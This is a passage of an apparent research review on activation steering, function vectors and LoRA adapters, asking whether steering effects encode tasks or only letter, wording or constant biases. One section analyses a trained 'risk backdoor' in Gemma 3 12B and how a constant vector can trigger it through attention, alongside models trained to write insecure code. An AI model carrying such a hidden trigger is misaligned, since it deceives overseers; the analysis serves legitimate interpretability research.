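The column averages give an estimate of how much of the effect comes from a fixed preference for letters and how much from a fixed preference for meanings. Over the six assignments, every label takes every letter equally often, so a preference for letters averages to zero in the last column and a preference for meanings averages to zero in the middle one. The middle column averages 3.60 and the last column 1.01. If the effect is a sum of two such preferences, these averages should add up to the original effect of 4.63, and they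 add up to 4.61. On this estimate, about 78% of the original gain was attached to the letters and 22% to the meanings.

In this design each letter always appears in the same row of the list, so Gao and colleagues also shuffled the rows and replaced A, B and C with X, Y and Z or with 1, 2 and 3. In all four models, the effect followed the identifier's place in its alphabet or number sequence more than its row. The effect was also much weaker with new identifiers, falling in Mistral from 4.68 with A/B/C to 0.97 with X/Y/Z and 0.32 with digits. Most of it therefore seems to depend on the specific letters A, B and C. In Qwen, however, the effect followed meanings (2.20) more than identifiers (1.55).

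Extracting the vector at the end of the scenario, before the model had seen the answer options, reduced the letter effect by 98%. With vectors of equal length, halfway through the network the effect on meanings was slightly larger than the effect on letters, but at three quarters of the depth the letter effect was clearly larger.

The letter effect is also concentrated in a few directions. The part of the vector in the directions to which the letter logits are most sensitive has 15% of the vector's squared length but kept 96% of the effect, while the rest kept 1%. Removing the sensitive directions did not make the vector's effect follow meanings better.

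The pattern does not hold on every dataset. On MNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, the average effect again favoured letters for every model except Qwen. On Social Chemistry 101, where the task is to judge whether actions are bad, ok or good, the average effect followed meanings under all five reassignments. But for three of the four models, those experiments steered at earlier layers than the NormBank experiments, so the difference may come from the choice of layer rather than the dataset.

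Content tracking requires more than following the meanings of the letters. A vector that pushed every behaviour towards "expected" would pass the reassignment test, because the model would translate "expected" into whichever letter stands for it. The effect would depend on the answer key but not on whether the person cooking is a chef or an engineer.

### More than a list of output words

Tasks with a different answer for each query are harder to solve with this kind of shortcut. When Todd and colleagues inserted words into the sentence "When I think of the word 'x', it usually means" and let GPT-J write five tokens, the correct antonym appeared 0.3% of the time. With the antonym function vector, it appeared 67.7% of the time. The vector also raised antonym accuracy from 2.4% to 52.7% in "The word x can be understood as a synonym for", although that sentence should end in a synonym. To produce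 these results, a uniform shift would have to raise the correct antonym above all other words for many different queries, including in a context that favours synonyms.

To test whether a function vector is just a list of favoured words, the researchers read its token probabilities with the logit lens. For the capitals task, the top tokens were cities such as "Moscow" and "Bangkok". For antonyms, they included "lesser", "negate" and "destroy", which suggest reversal but are not answers to particular queries. The researchers then optimised new vectors to reproduce these probabilities, either for the top 100 tokens or for the whole vocabulary, and measured the new vectors' accuracy on bare queries.

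| Task | Function vector | Matches top 100 tokens | Matches whole vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonyms | 48.2% | 4.8% | 39.6% |
| Capitalisation | 70.5% | 5.7% | 51.5% |
| Capitals of countries | 83.2% | 58.1% | 29.0% |
| English to French | 44.7% | 4.8% | 42.0% |
| Present to past | 19.7% | 4.4% | 6.8% |
| Singular to plural | 47.0% | 23.3% | 27.4% |

Matching the top 100 tokens recovers much of the accuracy for capitals but very little for antonyms. This fits the idea that a model can often pick out the right capital once all capitals rank high, while antonyms have no similarly small set of answers to promote. Todd and colleagues conclude that a function vector usually contains information beyond its top output words.

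The vectors that match the whole vocabulary are harder to interpret. The vocabulary has many more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions, so an exact match would nearly reproduce the original vector's direction, along with any task information in it. Their good results on antonyms and French therefore do not show that promoting words is sufficient. Because of the final normalisation, reconstructed vectors, including the top-100 versions, may also have the wrong strength, which could partly explain any failures.

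Todd and colleagues also found that function vectors have almost no effect when added to late layers, where a vector that directly promoted the answer words should still work. They take this as evidence that function vectors trigger nonlinear computation in the middle layers. The result rules out direct promotion, but a linear transformation on the way to the output, like the rotation Yang and colleagues found for their early-layer vectors, could also explain it.

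Their argument that no fixed offset between words can produce antonyms also applies to every other task in which repeating the operation returns the starting word. But other simple operations could still work. For example, if antonyms had exactly opposite vectors, multiplying by −1 would turn each word into the other.

### Mappings that one task vector fails to carry

Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025) explored this possibility in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* by looking for tasks that a single task vector cannot perform. They combined a task with its inverse, so that the model must turn "a" into "A" but "B" into "b". Each input still has one correct answer. The table shows Llama-7B's accuracy with ten demonstrations, and with a task vector but no demonstrations.

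| Task | One direction: demonstrations / vector | Reverse: demonstrations / vector | Both together: demonstrations / vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower to upper case | 100% / 91% | 100% / 99% | 100% / 55% |
| Present tense to "-ing" form | 99% / 95% | 100% / 97% | 80% / 41% |
| Singular to plural | 88% / 78% | 94% / 89% | 76% / 51% |
| English to Spanish | 92% / 88% | 89% / 75% | 64% / 43% |

The vectors work well for either direction alone, but they fail when the input has to determine the direction. In the letter task, the steered model gives the correct letter but gets its case wrong about half the time. Its answer therefore depends on which letter the input is, but not on whether that letter is already a capital. Copying and antonyms are exceptions, at 98% and 73%. The result is less clear for present and past tense, where even demonstrations reach only 52% on the combined task, compared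 with 33% for the vector.

Dong and colleagues explain the failure by proposing that a task vector acts like a single demonstration, formed as a weighted sum of the original ones. They analyse a simplified transformer whose attention is linear. From demonstrations (xᵢ, yᵢ), it estimates the mapping as a matrix proportional to Σ yᵢxᵢᵀ and applies that matrix to the query. If one vector replaces all the demonstrations with a single pair (x̄, ȳ), the matrix becomes ȳx̄ᵀ, and the output for a query x is

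ȳx̄ᵀx = (x̄·x) ȳ.

Every output now points along ȳ, and the query affects only its length and sign. Suppose this matrix must turn x into y and y back into x. Both words then lie along ȳ, so y = cx and x = cy for some number c. Then c² = 1, so y must equal x or −x. The first case is copying, and the second is a mapping between exact opposites, which the researchers identify with antonyms.

This would explain why antonyms are among the easier tasks for a single vector, even though no fixed offset can handle them. Success on antonyms is good evidence against a fixed offset, but weaker evidence that a vector can encode an arbitrary rule.

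However, the derivation fits the experiment less neatly than it appears to. If every output had to lie along one direction, a single vector could not turn 26 different letters into their capitals, yet it does so with 91% accuracy. Real transformers avoid this limit because they add their updates to the residual stream, which preserves the letter's own representation. But then a matrix of the same simple form could also swap cases. Suppose that subtracting a lower-case letter's representation from its capital's gives the same vector d for every letter. The update then only has to add d to lower-case letters and subtract it from capitals, which requires x̄·x to be +1 for lower-case letters and −1 for capitals.

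The failure may have a simpler cause. The vector comes from the last arrow of a prompt that ends with its own query, and that query needs only one of the two conversions. The state at the arrow may therefore specify "make it a capital" or "make it lower case" instead of the rule for choosing between them. Such a vector would be right about half the time on a mixed set, as observed. Sorting the errors by the case of the query letter in the extraction prompt would show whether this is the cause.

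If one vector acts like one demonstration, several vectors should raise accuracy further. Dong and colleagues tested this in Llama-13B using prompts that contained demonstrations, and replaced the state at each arrow with a separate vector. On the combined tasks, prompts with four demonstrations scored 67.2% without vectors, 70.4% with one vector at the last arrow and 72.5% with a vector at each arrow. The gain from the additional vectors is consistent with their account but small. Adding demonstrations helped more, since accuracy with a single vector rose from 50.7% with no demonstrations to 60.4% with one and 70.4% with four.

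## When does variation across inputs come from something other than the task?

Steering often works on one input and fails on another that calls for the same behaviour. This variation may have nothing to do with the task. The effect can depend on which letter stands for the target answer, the wording of the prompt, how strongly the model already favoured the answer, or a rule the experimenter built into the edit.

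### Examples that move the wrong way

Tan and colleagues measured how much steering varies from example to example in 40 datasets, most of them about personas and attitudes, such as a preference for immediate rewards. Each question offers two answers, A and B, one of which shows the target behaviour. The researchers applied difference-in-means to the activations at the answer letter and added the resulting vector at the last token, in a middle layer of Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat.

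Steerability is their name for the slope of the target's margin m against the multiplier λ. For a single example x and their seven multipliers, it equals

s(x) = Σ λ m(x, λ) / 7,

because the multipliers average zero and their squares sum to 7. A negative slope means that adding the vector makes the target behaviour less likely. The slope for a dataset is the average of the slopes for its examples. All 40 datasets contained examples with negative slopes, and in several datasets these made up almost half.

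The slopes tended to form one cluster in datasets that were easy to steer and more often formed two in datasets that were hard to steer, where one cluster sometimes lay below zero. The answer format accounts for part of this pattern. Tan and colleagues had made A and B the target equally often, but some vectors still worked better with one letter. A vector for accepting neutral changes to the model's goals worked better when the target was B, and one for self-awareness worked better when it was A. In the persona datasets, where the answers also read "Yes" or "No", vectors generally worked better when the target was "Yes". The format explained a large share of the variance in some datasets.

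A constant preference for one letter could produce two such clusters. Suppose that a vector raises the margin of A over B by 2 on every question and also raises the margin of the target by 0.5. The target's margin then rises by 2.5 when the target is A and falls by 1.5 when it is B. Half of a balanced dataset moves the wrong way because the target letter changes, although the effect never depends on what the question is about. The margin of A over B rises by 2.5 in the first case and 1.5 in the second, so most of the effect is constant.

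Balancing the training data should have prevented this. The difference between the activations for A and B enters the average with opposite signs in the two halves of the data, so it cancels if it is the same in both. Either the difference is not the same in both halves, or later layers turn even a vector without this difference into a preference for one letter. Contextual calibration would not help, because it corrects the starting margin but not the change due to steering.

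The dataset seems to matter more than the choice of model. Datasets that were easy to steer in Llama were mostly easy to steer in Qwen too, with a rank correlation of 0.77. The amount of variation within each dataset was less consistent between the models, with a correlation of 0.47.

### Seven ways to build a vector

If poor training prompts caused the wrong-way effects, better prompts should reduce them. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, using 36 datasets of the same kind and Llama-2-7B-Chat. They made seven types of training prompt, each with a different combination of one or more of three ingredients: an answer letter already filled in, an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, and five worked examples. For each prompt type and dataset, they built a vector from 250 examples and measured its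 effect on 500 others, always with the same test format.

All seven prompt types raised the target's average margin, and none was clearly the best. The margin fell for about a third of examples. This share ranged from 29 to 43% across prompt types, but from 3 to 50% across datasets. Vectors for the same behaviour also differed considerably, with cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86.

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* extends this analysis by comparing the prompt types on individual examples. The effects of different prompt types correlated strongly across datasets, often above 0.8, but the correlations across individual examples were mixed and sometimes negative. The same behaviours therefore tend to respond to steering whichever prompt type is used, but which questions respond depends a lot on how the experimenter built the vector. If the content of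 the question were the main cause of the variation, different vectors for the same behaviour should mostly have their largest effects on the same questions.

Braun and colleagues found two properties of the training activations that predict reliable steering. One is directional agreement. Each training pair gives a difference d between the activation with the target answer and the activation with the other answer, and the steering vector v is the average of these differences. The higher the average cosine similarity between d and v, the larger the effect and the fewer the wrong-way examples. The other is how well the two sets of activations separate along v, measured by

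d′ = |μ₊ − μ₋| / √((σ₊² + σ₋²) / 2),

where μ₊ and μ₋ are the mean positions of the two sets along v, and σ₊ and σ₋ are their standard deviations. For the six most steerable datasets, the average effect was between 2.12 and 3.15, depending on the prompt type, and 9.5 to 22.5% of examples moved the wrong way.

Part of the link between agreement and effect size may come from the length of the vector. If all the differences have the same length r, their average cosine similarity with their mean v is ‖v‖ / r. Differences that point in many directions therefore average to a short vector, and the researchers added each vector without rescaling it. Length does not explain why steering moves some examples the wrong way, because at low strengths doubling the vector roughly doubles each effect without changing its sign.

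High agreement among the differences also does not show that the vector represents the behaviour. If the target answer were always A, every difference would include the change from B to A. The differences would agree closely and steering would be reliable, but the vector might encode little more than a preference for the letter A.

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* reports that adding instructions or worked examples to the training prompts made the activation differences agree much more closely, but the resulting vectors were no more reliable. An instruction adds the same text to every training prompt, so the differences may agree because they all include the effect of that text. When the prompt type is fixed, agreement predicts which datasets will respond well to steering, but raising agreement by rewriting the prompts doesn't seem to improve steering.

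The same work concludes that steering fails where a single direction approximates the behaviour poorly. It also finds that linear classifiers can separate the two sets of activations even in a dataset that is hard to steer. This is weak evidence that a better direction exists, because the classifiers had 1,000 activations with 4,096 dimensions each, and with so many dimensions a linear classifier can usually separate even randomly labelled points.

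### Transfer to new prompts

An effect can also vary with wording that leaves the task unchanged. Tan and colleagues added sentences such as "You believe you are not being watched by humans" to the system prompt or the user's message, then applied steering vectors built without those sentences. Steerability was lower on average under the new prompts, but across datasets it correlated with the original steerability at 0.89 in Llama and 0.69 in Qwen. Vectors tended to transfer better between prompts on which the unsteered model behaved similarly, but this relationship was weak.

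Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, ran a larger test with 12 tasks, six models and eight templates per task. The antonym templates included "The opposite of hot is", "antonym(hot) =" and "What is the antonym of hot?". Nadaf computed each vector by averaging the last token's residual stream over 15 prompts with demonstrations and subtracting the average over 15 prompts without them. The paper calls these function vectors, although they are not built from selected attention heads. Applying each template's vector to the other seven templates gives 56 ordered pairs per task and model, or 4,032 in total. The table shows accuracy for five of the tasks in Llama-3.1-8B, at the best layer and strength.

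| Task | Same template | New template |
|---|---|---|
| Antonyms | 73.8% | 74.4% |
| Capitals of countries | 66.5% | 63.2% |
| English to Spanish | 83.3% | 65.6% |
| Present to past | 89.2% | 79.3% |
| Singular to plural | 84.5% | 88.7% |

Most vectors lose little accuracy on a new template. Similarity of style also made little difference. In the same model, vectors averaged 42.4% on templates of the same style, such as when both were phrased as questions, and 43.8% on those of a different style.

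This is weaker evidence of task encoding than it appears, because every template contains a word that names the task, such as "antonym" or "opposite", so the prompts already partly specify the task. A vector that only made the model reply immediately with a single word, instead of a line break or an explanation, could transfer to all the templates. Consistent with this, steering worked best on tasks that the unsteered model already did well (correlations between 0.72 and 0.87). A stricter test would put the antonym vector into a template that asks for a synonym or a translation.

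Nadaf attributes failures on new templates mostly to the vector itself. A vector's accuracy on its own template predicted its accuracy on the others, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.93. Some of that correlation may reflect differences in task difficulty, since the task alone explains 40 to 58% of the variance in transfer accuracy. The explanation also does not fully fit the largest drop, on the English-to-Spanish task, where accuracy fell from 83.3% on the vectors' own templates to 65.6% on others. Nadaf attributes this drop to a few weak source vectors, but a vector that was equally weak on every template would lower both averages by the same amount, so the gap must come from vectors that do worse on other templates than on their own.

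Two further measurements help to interpret a failure. Suppose that a vector built from template P fails on template Q.

- If the vector also fails on P, it is simply a poor vector, and the result says little about the model.
- If a vector built from Q fails on Q as well, the model may be unable to do the task with that wording.
- If both vectors work on their own templates, the vector from P depends on something specific to P.

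Even in the last case, the failure is evidence that this vector does not encode the task in general, but it does not show that the model lacks a task encoding. The model may have one that works across templates and that the vector only partly captures.

Successful results call for similar caution because these accuracies are averages. Steering lowered average accuracy in at most 1% of cases, but Nadaf points out that many individual examples could still have moved the wrong way.

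### Conditions that the experimenter builds in

In all these experiments, the edit itself was the same on every input. Some methods vary it deliberately, so that steering affects only the inputs that need it. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, describe one such method, CAST, which Lee and colleagues introduced in 2025. It makes a yes-or-no decision by comparing the hidden state h with a direction c that represents the condition. Leaving out a step that reduces the number of dimensions, the rule is

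h′ = h + αv if cos(h, c) > τ, and h′ = h otherwise,

where τ is a threshold. With a suitable c, a vector for refusal could act only on harmful requests.

Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2025), in *Sensing and Steering Stereotypes*, scale the edit by the input's own projection on the steering direction. If v has length one, the edit is

h′ = h + λ(h·v)v.

With λ = −1, the edit removes the component of h along v, which makes it a "set" edit with a target strength of zero. The researchers built v to represent gender and measured bias as the probability of female words minus the probability of male words. Inputs with a stronger bias changed more, as we would expect from the formula. With a positive λ, the edit would amplify whichever leaning the input already had, so its effect would depend on the input even though no task was involved.

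A direction can also track the output closely without fully controlling it. In both Mistral-Nemo-12B and Llama-3.1-8B, the projection on v correlated with the bias at 0.98. Removing this projection reduced the typical size of the bias from 0.65 to 0.02 in Mistral-Nemo but only to 0.32 in Llama. Llama probably retains information about gender outside this direction.

Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues replace the yes-or-no decision with a gate g that varies smoothly between 0 and 1. For any steering edit T, their method (DSAS) computes

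h′ = (1 − g(h)) h + g(h) T(h), where g(h) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ·h + b))).

If T adds αv, this simplifies to h′ = h + g(h)αv. The gate is a separate classifier in each layer, and it sets the steering strength for each token. To train it, the experimenter supplies "source" texts that need steering, such as toxic ones, and "control" texts that don't. In the paper's illustration, ordinary steering towards "pear" makes the model mention pears whatever the prompt is about, while the gated version does so only when the prompt is about fruit.

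A gate can make even a bias-like vector look selective. If everything after the edit were linear, steering would change the logits by g(h)αWv. This change would be large on source texts and close to zero on control texts only because of the gate g(h), since the model would respond to v in the same way on both.

In one variant of DSAS, the gate's selectivity came from the texts and the penalty that the experimenters chose. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues trained the gate together with the steering edit, whose only aim was to make activations on source texts resemble those on wanted texts. The gate settled near 1 for all inputs. To make it selective, they had to add a penalty for changing the activations on control texts.

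Attributing an effect's dependence on the input to the model requires evidence that the model's later layers respond differently to the same edit. An experimenter can test this by holding the gate at 1 for every input, or by using the same strength for every input in the projection method, and then measuring the effects again. Any remaining variation arises inside the model, though it may still come from letters or wording rather than the task.

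Even if the gate classifies texts accurately, later layers may not use the information that lets it do so, as with the hidden bit in the experiments of Shih and colleagues. A more direct test would be to remove the gate's direction θ from the unsteered model and check whether the model's behaviour changes.

### Crossing the possible causes

The most direct way to tell these causes apart is to vary them independently, which statisticians call a crossed design. Suppose a model labels film reviews by answering A or B. Each review appears with two answer keys, one in which A means "positive" and B means "negative", and one in which the letters are swapped. Each version appears in the same two templates. The table gives invented numbers for how much steering changes the margin of A over B. The margin is always measured as A over B, whichever letter means "positive".

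| Review | A stands for | Correct letter | Template 1 | Template 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | positive | A | +2.5 | +0.5 |
| Favourable | negative | B | −0.5 | −2.5 |
| Unfavourable | positive | B | +1.5 | −0.5 |
| Unfavourable | negative | A | +0.5 | −1.5 |

Simple averages separate the causes:

- **Letter.** The average change is +1 in template 1 and −1 in template 2. The vector favours A with one wording and B with the other.
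- **Label.** In template 1, the change averages 2 when A stands for "positive" and 0 when it stands for "negative". Half of the difference is 1, which is a push towards "positive" whatever the review says. Template 2 gives the same value.
- **Task.** In template 1, the change averages 1.5 when A is correct and 0.5 when B is correct. Half of the difference is 0.5, and this is the part that follows the right answer. It is also 0.5 in template 2.

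The part of the change that follows the task is therefore the same in both templates, but it accounts for only 11% of the mean squared change. In template 1, the correct letter's margin changes by +2.5, +0.5, −1.5 and +0.5 across the four rows. The margin falls in one row even though the task part is positive in all four. In template 2, the letter preference is reversed, so the margin falls in a different row.

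Without the second answer key, the experimenter would see only +2.5 for favourable reviews and +1.5 for unfavourable ones in template 1. This difference might mean that the vector follows the task, or that it links favourable reviews to the letter A whatever A stands for. Swapping the letters rules out the second explanation here, because both kinds of review average +1 over the two keys.

The starting margin needs a separate check. If the unsteered model favours the correct letter by 2 in every row, a vector that merely increases every margin by 25% will also produce a task part of 0.5.

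Reviews that the model gets wrong would expose such a vector, but they may differ from the others in more than their starting margin. The model may have misread them, and restating the task would not correct that, so a missing gain on these reviews is only weak evidence against task encoding. A better test compares each review with itself at different starting margins, for example by running it with and without an added sentence such as "The answer is usually B".

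Each review needs eight versions, one for each combination of two keys, two templates and two starting margins. Listing the options in both orders would double this to sixteen, and would separate a preference for the letter A from a preference for the first row.

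## Can a constant vector act conditionally, and can fine-tuning act like a constant vector?

A steering vector is the same on every input, but its effect can depend on a few words elsewhere in the prompt. Fine-tuning, which can change a model differently on every input, sometimes adds nearly the same vector everywhere. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports evidence of both in one model, Gemma 3 12B. An effect that changes with the input therefore may not come from an encoded task, and a constant vector may not act like a trained bias.

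In out-of-context reasoning, a fine-tuned model uses what it learned from its training examples to answer prompts of a different kind. The researchers studied four tasks.

| Task | Training examples | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Risky or safe choices | Always take the gamble, or always the safe option | Describe one's own attitude to risk |
| Functions | Outputs of a function with a random name, such as f(x) = 3x + 2 | Describe the function in words or code |
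| Locations | Distances and directions from "City 12345" to real cities | Name the city and answer questions about it |
| Risk backdoor | Risky choices if the prompt contains a trigger, safe choices otherwise | Report the backdoor |

### What the adapters learned

The researchers fine-tuned with LoRA, whose trained low-rank update BA is called an adapter. For an input x, the adapter adds

Δh(x) = s Σ b(i) (a(i)·x),

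where s is a fixed scale, a(i) is a row of A and b(i) a column of B. The researchers used rank 64, so the sum has 64 terms and could point in a different direction at every token.

On three tasks, an adapter on a single layer did at least as well as adapters on all layers. The best layer was 22 for risky and safe choices, 2 for the function 3x + 2, and 15 for a codename that stood for Tokyo. The researchers suggest that adapting only one layer avoids overfitting.

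They then recorded Δh at the last 20 tokens of a training example and the last 20 tokens of an unrelated passage about Nelson's pursuit of the French fleet before Trafalgar. For every task except the backdoor, which they left out, they calculated the absolute cosine similarity of Δh for all 780 pairs of positions. It was almost always close to 1. An adapter trained on gambles, for example, produced a Δh along nearly the same line on the naval passage as on its training data.

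Taking the absolute value discards the sign, and cosine similarity ignores length. If an adapter adds c(x)b, where only the strength c(x) varies, every pair scores exactly 1 whatever the strengths are. Wang and colleagues accordingly write that the adapter has learned to "(conditionally) add a vector along a single direction". That is a weaker claim than saying that it adds a constant vector. A measure of constancy would be

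R = ‖mean Δh‖² / mean ‖Δh‖²,

which is 1 if the adapter adds the same vector everywhere and 0 if the additions cancel out. The table applies it to three invented adapters.

| Strength at four tokens | Absolute cosine | R |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, 2.2, 1.8, 2.0 | 1 | 99.5% |
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 3.7 | 1 | 29% |
| 2, −2, 2, −2 | 1 | 0% |

A further experiment suggests that the real adapters differ from the last row. The researchers extracted a single vector from each adapter, using the first principal component of the recorded additions or the average of their directions, and set its length to the average strength over 20 tokens. If positive and negative strengths had been equally common, that average would have been close to zero and the vector would have had little effect. On the functions task, the extracted vectors matched the adapters in early layers, but their results varied more between runs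 and they generalised less well. The shortfall could come from variation in strength, which a fixed vector cannot reproduce, or from parts of the adapter that lie outside the main direction.

Vectors that the researchers trained from scratch matched or beat the adapters on every task except the backdoor. But for functions and locations, they added the vector only at the tokens of the codename, such as "City 12345", and left prompts without the codename unedited. The researchers, not the model, made the edit depend on the input. They added the vector at the last token of every prompt only in the two risk tasks.

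### Vectors and reports about oneself

In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) extended this work to models trained to write insecure code or to make a person say a secret word. They used a rank-1 adapter on a single layer, so the sum above has only one term. The table gives the share of answers in which the model described its trained behaviour correctly.

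| Edit | Risky choices | Insecure code | Secret word "ring" | Secret word "spring" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank-1 adapter | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| Vector extracted from activations | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Trained vector | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.61 |

Since the extracted vector loses at most 0.09 with its fixed strength, variation in the adapter's strength seems to matter little for these questions.

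Some of the questions are easy to answer with a uniform shift, though. One is "Do you write secure or insecure code?", to be answered in one word. A constant preference for "insecure" would produce the expected answer even if the model had no representation of its own behaviour. Asking for a dictionary definition of the secret word is a harder test, because making "ring" more likely is not enough to produce a definition. The vectors did about as well as the adapter in the secret-word setting too, although all the scores there were lower.

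The vectors were also not a general direction for self-knowledge. The risk vectors and the insecure-code vectors had cosine similarities from −0.27 to 0.19, and vectors from one setting produced correct reports in the other only 10 to 22% of the time.

### A fixed vector that responds to a trigger

The backdoor task requires the model to take risks when the trigger is present and avoid them when it is absent. Wang and colleagues trained a single vector for this task and added it at the last token in both cases. The steered model reached an accuracy of about 1.0 on new examples of the same kind.

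Accuracy on the out-of-distribution test was poor, and lower than the original model's. In this test the model must report its backdoor, so it measures self-description rather than the triggered behaviour. Adapters also failed the test, so the result does not show that a vector generalises less well than an adapter on this task.

A uniform shift could in principle imitate a backdoor. Suppose the trigger already makes the unsteered model slightly more likely to choose the risky option, so that the margin of the risky option over the safe one is −1 with the trigger and −3 without it. Adding 2 to the margin on every prompt gives +1 and −1, so the model now chooses the risky option with the trigger and the safe one without it, as the backdoor requires. But the same shift has to work for every question, so near-perfect accuracy would require the trigger's existing effect on the margin to exceed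 the differences in margin between questions. This seems unlikely for an arbitrary trigger.

### How a constant addition changes attention

Attention is a more plausible mechanism. At each token, an attention head computes a query q and compares it with a key k(j) from every position j that the token can attend to. The score for position j is q·k(j)/√n, where n is the dimension of q. The softmax of these scores gives the attention weights a(j).

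Adding v to the residual stream at the last token changes the query by W(Q)v, where W(Q) is the head's query matrix. If we ignore normalisation and the token's own key, each score changes by

δ(j) = (W(Q)v)·k(j)/√n.

The first factor is the same on every prompt. The key is not, because it comes from whatever text stands at position j. The new attention weights are

a′(j) = a(j) exp(δ(j)) / Σ a(i) exp(δ(i)).

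If δ is the same at every position, it cancels. In *Don't Lose Focus*, Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) derive this for vectors that an experimenter adds directly to the queries. They conclude that attention changes if and only if the shift varies across positions.

This allows a constant vector to act conditionally. Suppose the trigger originally receives 1% of the attention, and W(Q)v matches the trigger's key, so that δ is 5 there and 0 elsewhere. The trigger's share then rises to 60%. On a prompt without the trigger, δ is 0 everywhere and attention does not change. If the trigger's value vector pushes the output towards the risky option, the constant vector has an effect only when the trigger is present. Wang and colleagues propose an explanation of this kind, in which the value vectors at the trigger happen to align with the direction for risk.

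Luo and colleagues note that steering the residual stream also changes keys, values and MLP outputs, so their formula does not carry over exactly. It carries over better to the backdoor vector than to most others because that vector is added only to the last token. Earlier tokens cannot attend to later ones in a left-to-right model, so the keys and values of the whole preceding prompt stay the same in every layer. However, the shift in the last token's state equals v only where v is added. In later layers, it also includes the resulting changes in the outputs of the intervening heads and MLPs.

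In Gemma, a constant vector can also have a variable effect because the researchers added it to the output of an MLP, before a normalisation step that precedes the residual stream. The same vector therefore shifts the residual stream by a different amount depending on the MLP output. This variation depends only on the last token's own state, not directly on the trigger.

### Putting the original queries back

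Wang and colleagues tested whether queries matter by running the steered model but replacing the last token's queries with the base model's, from a chosen layer through the final layer. When they replaced the queries in all layers, the trigger no longer worked, as measured by the margin between the correct and incorrect answers.

The vector was still in the residual stream, where it could reach the values, the MLPs and the output. If it caused a uniform shift along any of these routes, the steering effect should have remained. The effect should also have remained if an MLP combined the vector with information about the trigger that the last token had already collected without steering. The result therefore favours a change in attention, though this change could still shift all the answers equally if the altered queries read from a token present in every prompt.

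The researchers call this evidence preliminary. The experiment does not identify which heads respond or show that they attend more to the trigger, so much of the proposed mechanism remains untested. Replacing all queries also combines states from two different runs, which may disturb the model in other ways. Two more targeted tests could check the explanation. If it is right, blocking only the attention from the last token to the trigger should remove the backdoor, and inserting the steered queries into the unsteered model should restore at least part of it.

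Attention need not play this role in other steering vectors. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha, 2026) found that freezing all attention scores weakened steering by only 8.83% across three model families, in a case study where the vectors worked mainly through values. In the reasoning experiments of Sinii and colleagues, adding the penultimate-layer vector to any single head's queries or keys also had little effect. Unlike a backdoor, those vectors promote a behaviour in general and don't depend on finding a particular word in the prompt.

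Even without a trigger, later layers make the effect of a constant edit depend partly on the token, though much of the shift still points in a common direction. Sinii and colleagues tracked the shift caused by a vector through the layers of Qwen2.5-Math-7B. One layer after the edit, the shifts at individual tokens had a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their average. The similarity fell in later layers, though never below 0.3, and rose again towards the output.

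### Constant traces of narrow training

The near-constant changes in Gemma might be peculiar to LoRA or to out-of-context reasoning. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found similar changes in 33 fine-tuned models, built from seven original models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The fine-tuning data included false facts about baking cakes, risky financial advice and a game with a forbidden word.

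The researchers ran 10,000 samples of ordinary text through each model before and after fine-tuning, and averaged the difference in middle-layer activations at each of the first five tokens. These averages revealed the subject of the fine-tuning even though the sample texts were unrelated to it. For a model fine-tuned on cakes, the averages decoded to words such as "culinary", and adding them to the model's activations produced text that resembled the training documents. A language model given these results and allowed to send the models five prompts identified the general aim of the training in 91% of cases. Without the results, it did so in 39% of cases, even with 50 prompts.

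Averaging a change over many texts isolates its constant part but does not measure its variable part, which could be of similar size in these models. Minder and colleagues showed that the constant part matters by replacing the component along the average difference with its value in the original model. Prediction of the fine-tuning data became worse in all three models they tested. In two of the three, prediction of ordinary text improved, which suggests that the shift had been active on text where it did not help.

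The training data may explain this. If every document is about cakes, a constant push towards cakes lowers the loss on all of them. Minder and colleagues tested this explanation by mixing in unrelated text. One unrelated text for every ten training documents substantially reduced the traces, and with two for every document, the steering results approached those of a model that had not been fine-tuned. The models may have learned to apply the change selectively, but some may simply have learned less, since the smallest Llama model also absorbed the false facts less well. Broad training of the kind that turns a base model into a chat assistant left few or no traces.

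The same explanation fits the adapters of Wang and colleagues, which were trained on gambles, with no passages about Trafalgar on which they should stay inactive. Backdoor training penalises a constant push towards risk, and it gave even a fixed vector a conditional effect. Whether an effect is constant thus seems to depend at least as much on what the training examples require as on whether the experimenter trains weights or a vector.

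### Adapters whose strength can be read off

A rank-1 adapter adds b(a·x), so how much a·x varies across tokens shows how conditional the edit is. Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025), in *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, trained such adapters on every MLP and attention matrix of Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct, using 1,000 worked solutions from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. On three benchmarks, the adapters recovered 73 to 90% of the improvement from full fine-tuning.

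The model contains 448 of these adapters, each with one strength per token, which can be positive or negative. In the researchers' examples, strengths peak on specific content. One adapter responds to the word "Wait", another to single-letter variables and exponents, and a third to numbers that mark positions in a molecule. Yet every adapter would pass the comparison of absolute cosines perfectly, because it can add only multiples of b. These adapters resemble the second or third row of the invented table more than the first.

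The researchers acknowledge that their examples are a favourable selection. A language model judged only 22% of the adapters to have one clear meaning, about the same rate as for ordinary MLP neurons. An adapter without a clear meaning can still vary strongly with the input, so the low rate weakens the interpretation of the adapters more than the evidence that their effects are conditional. Calculating R for all 448 adapters would show how much of each edit is constant.

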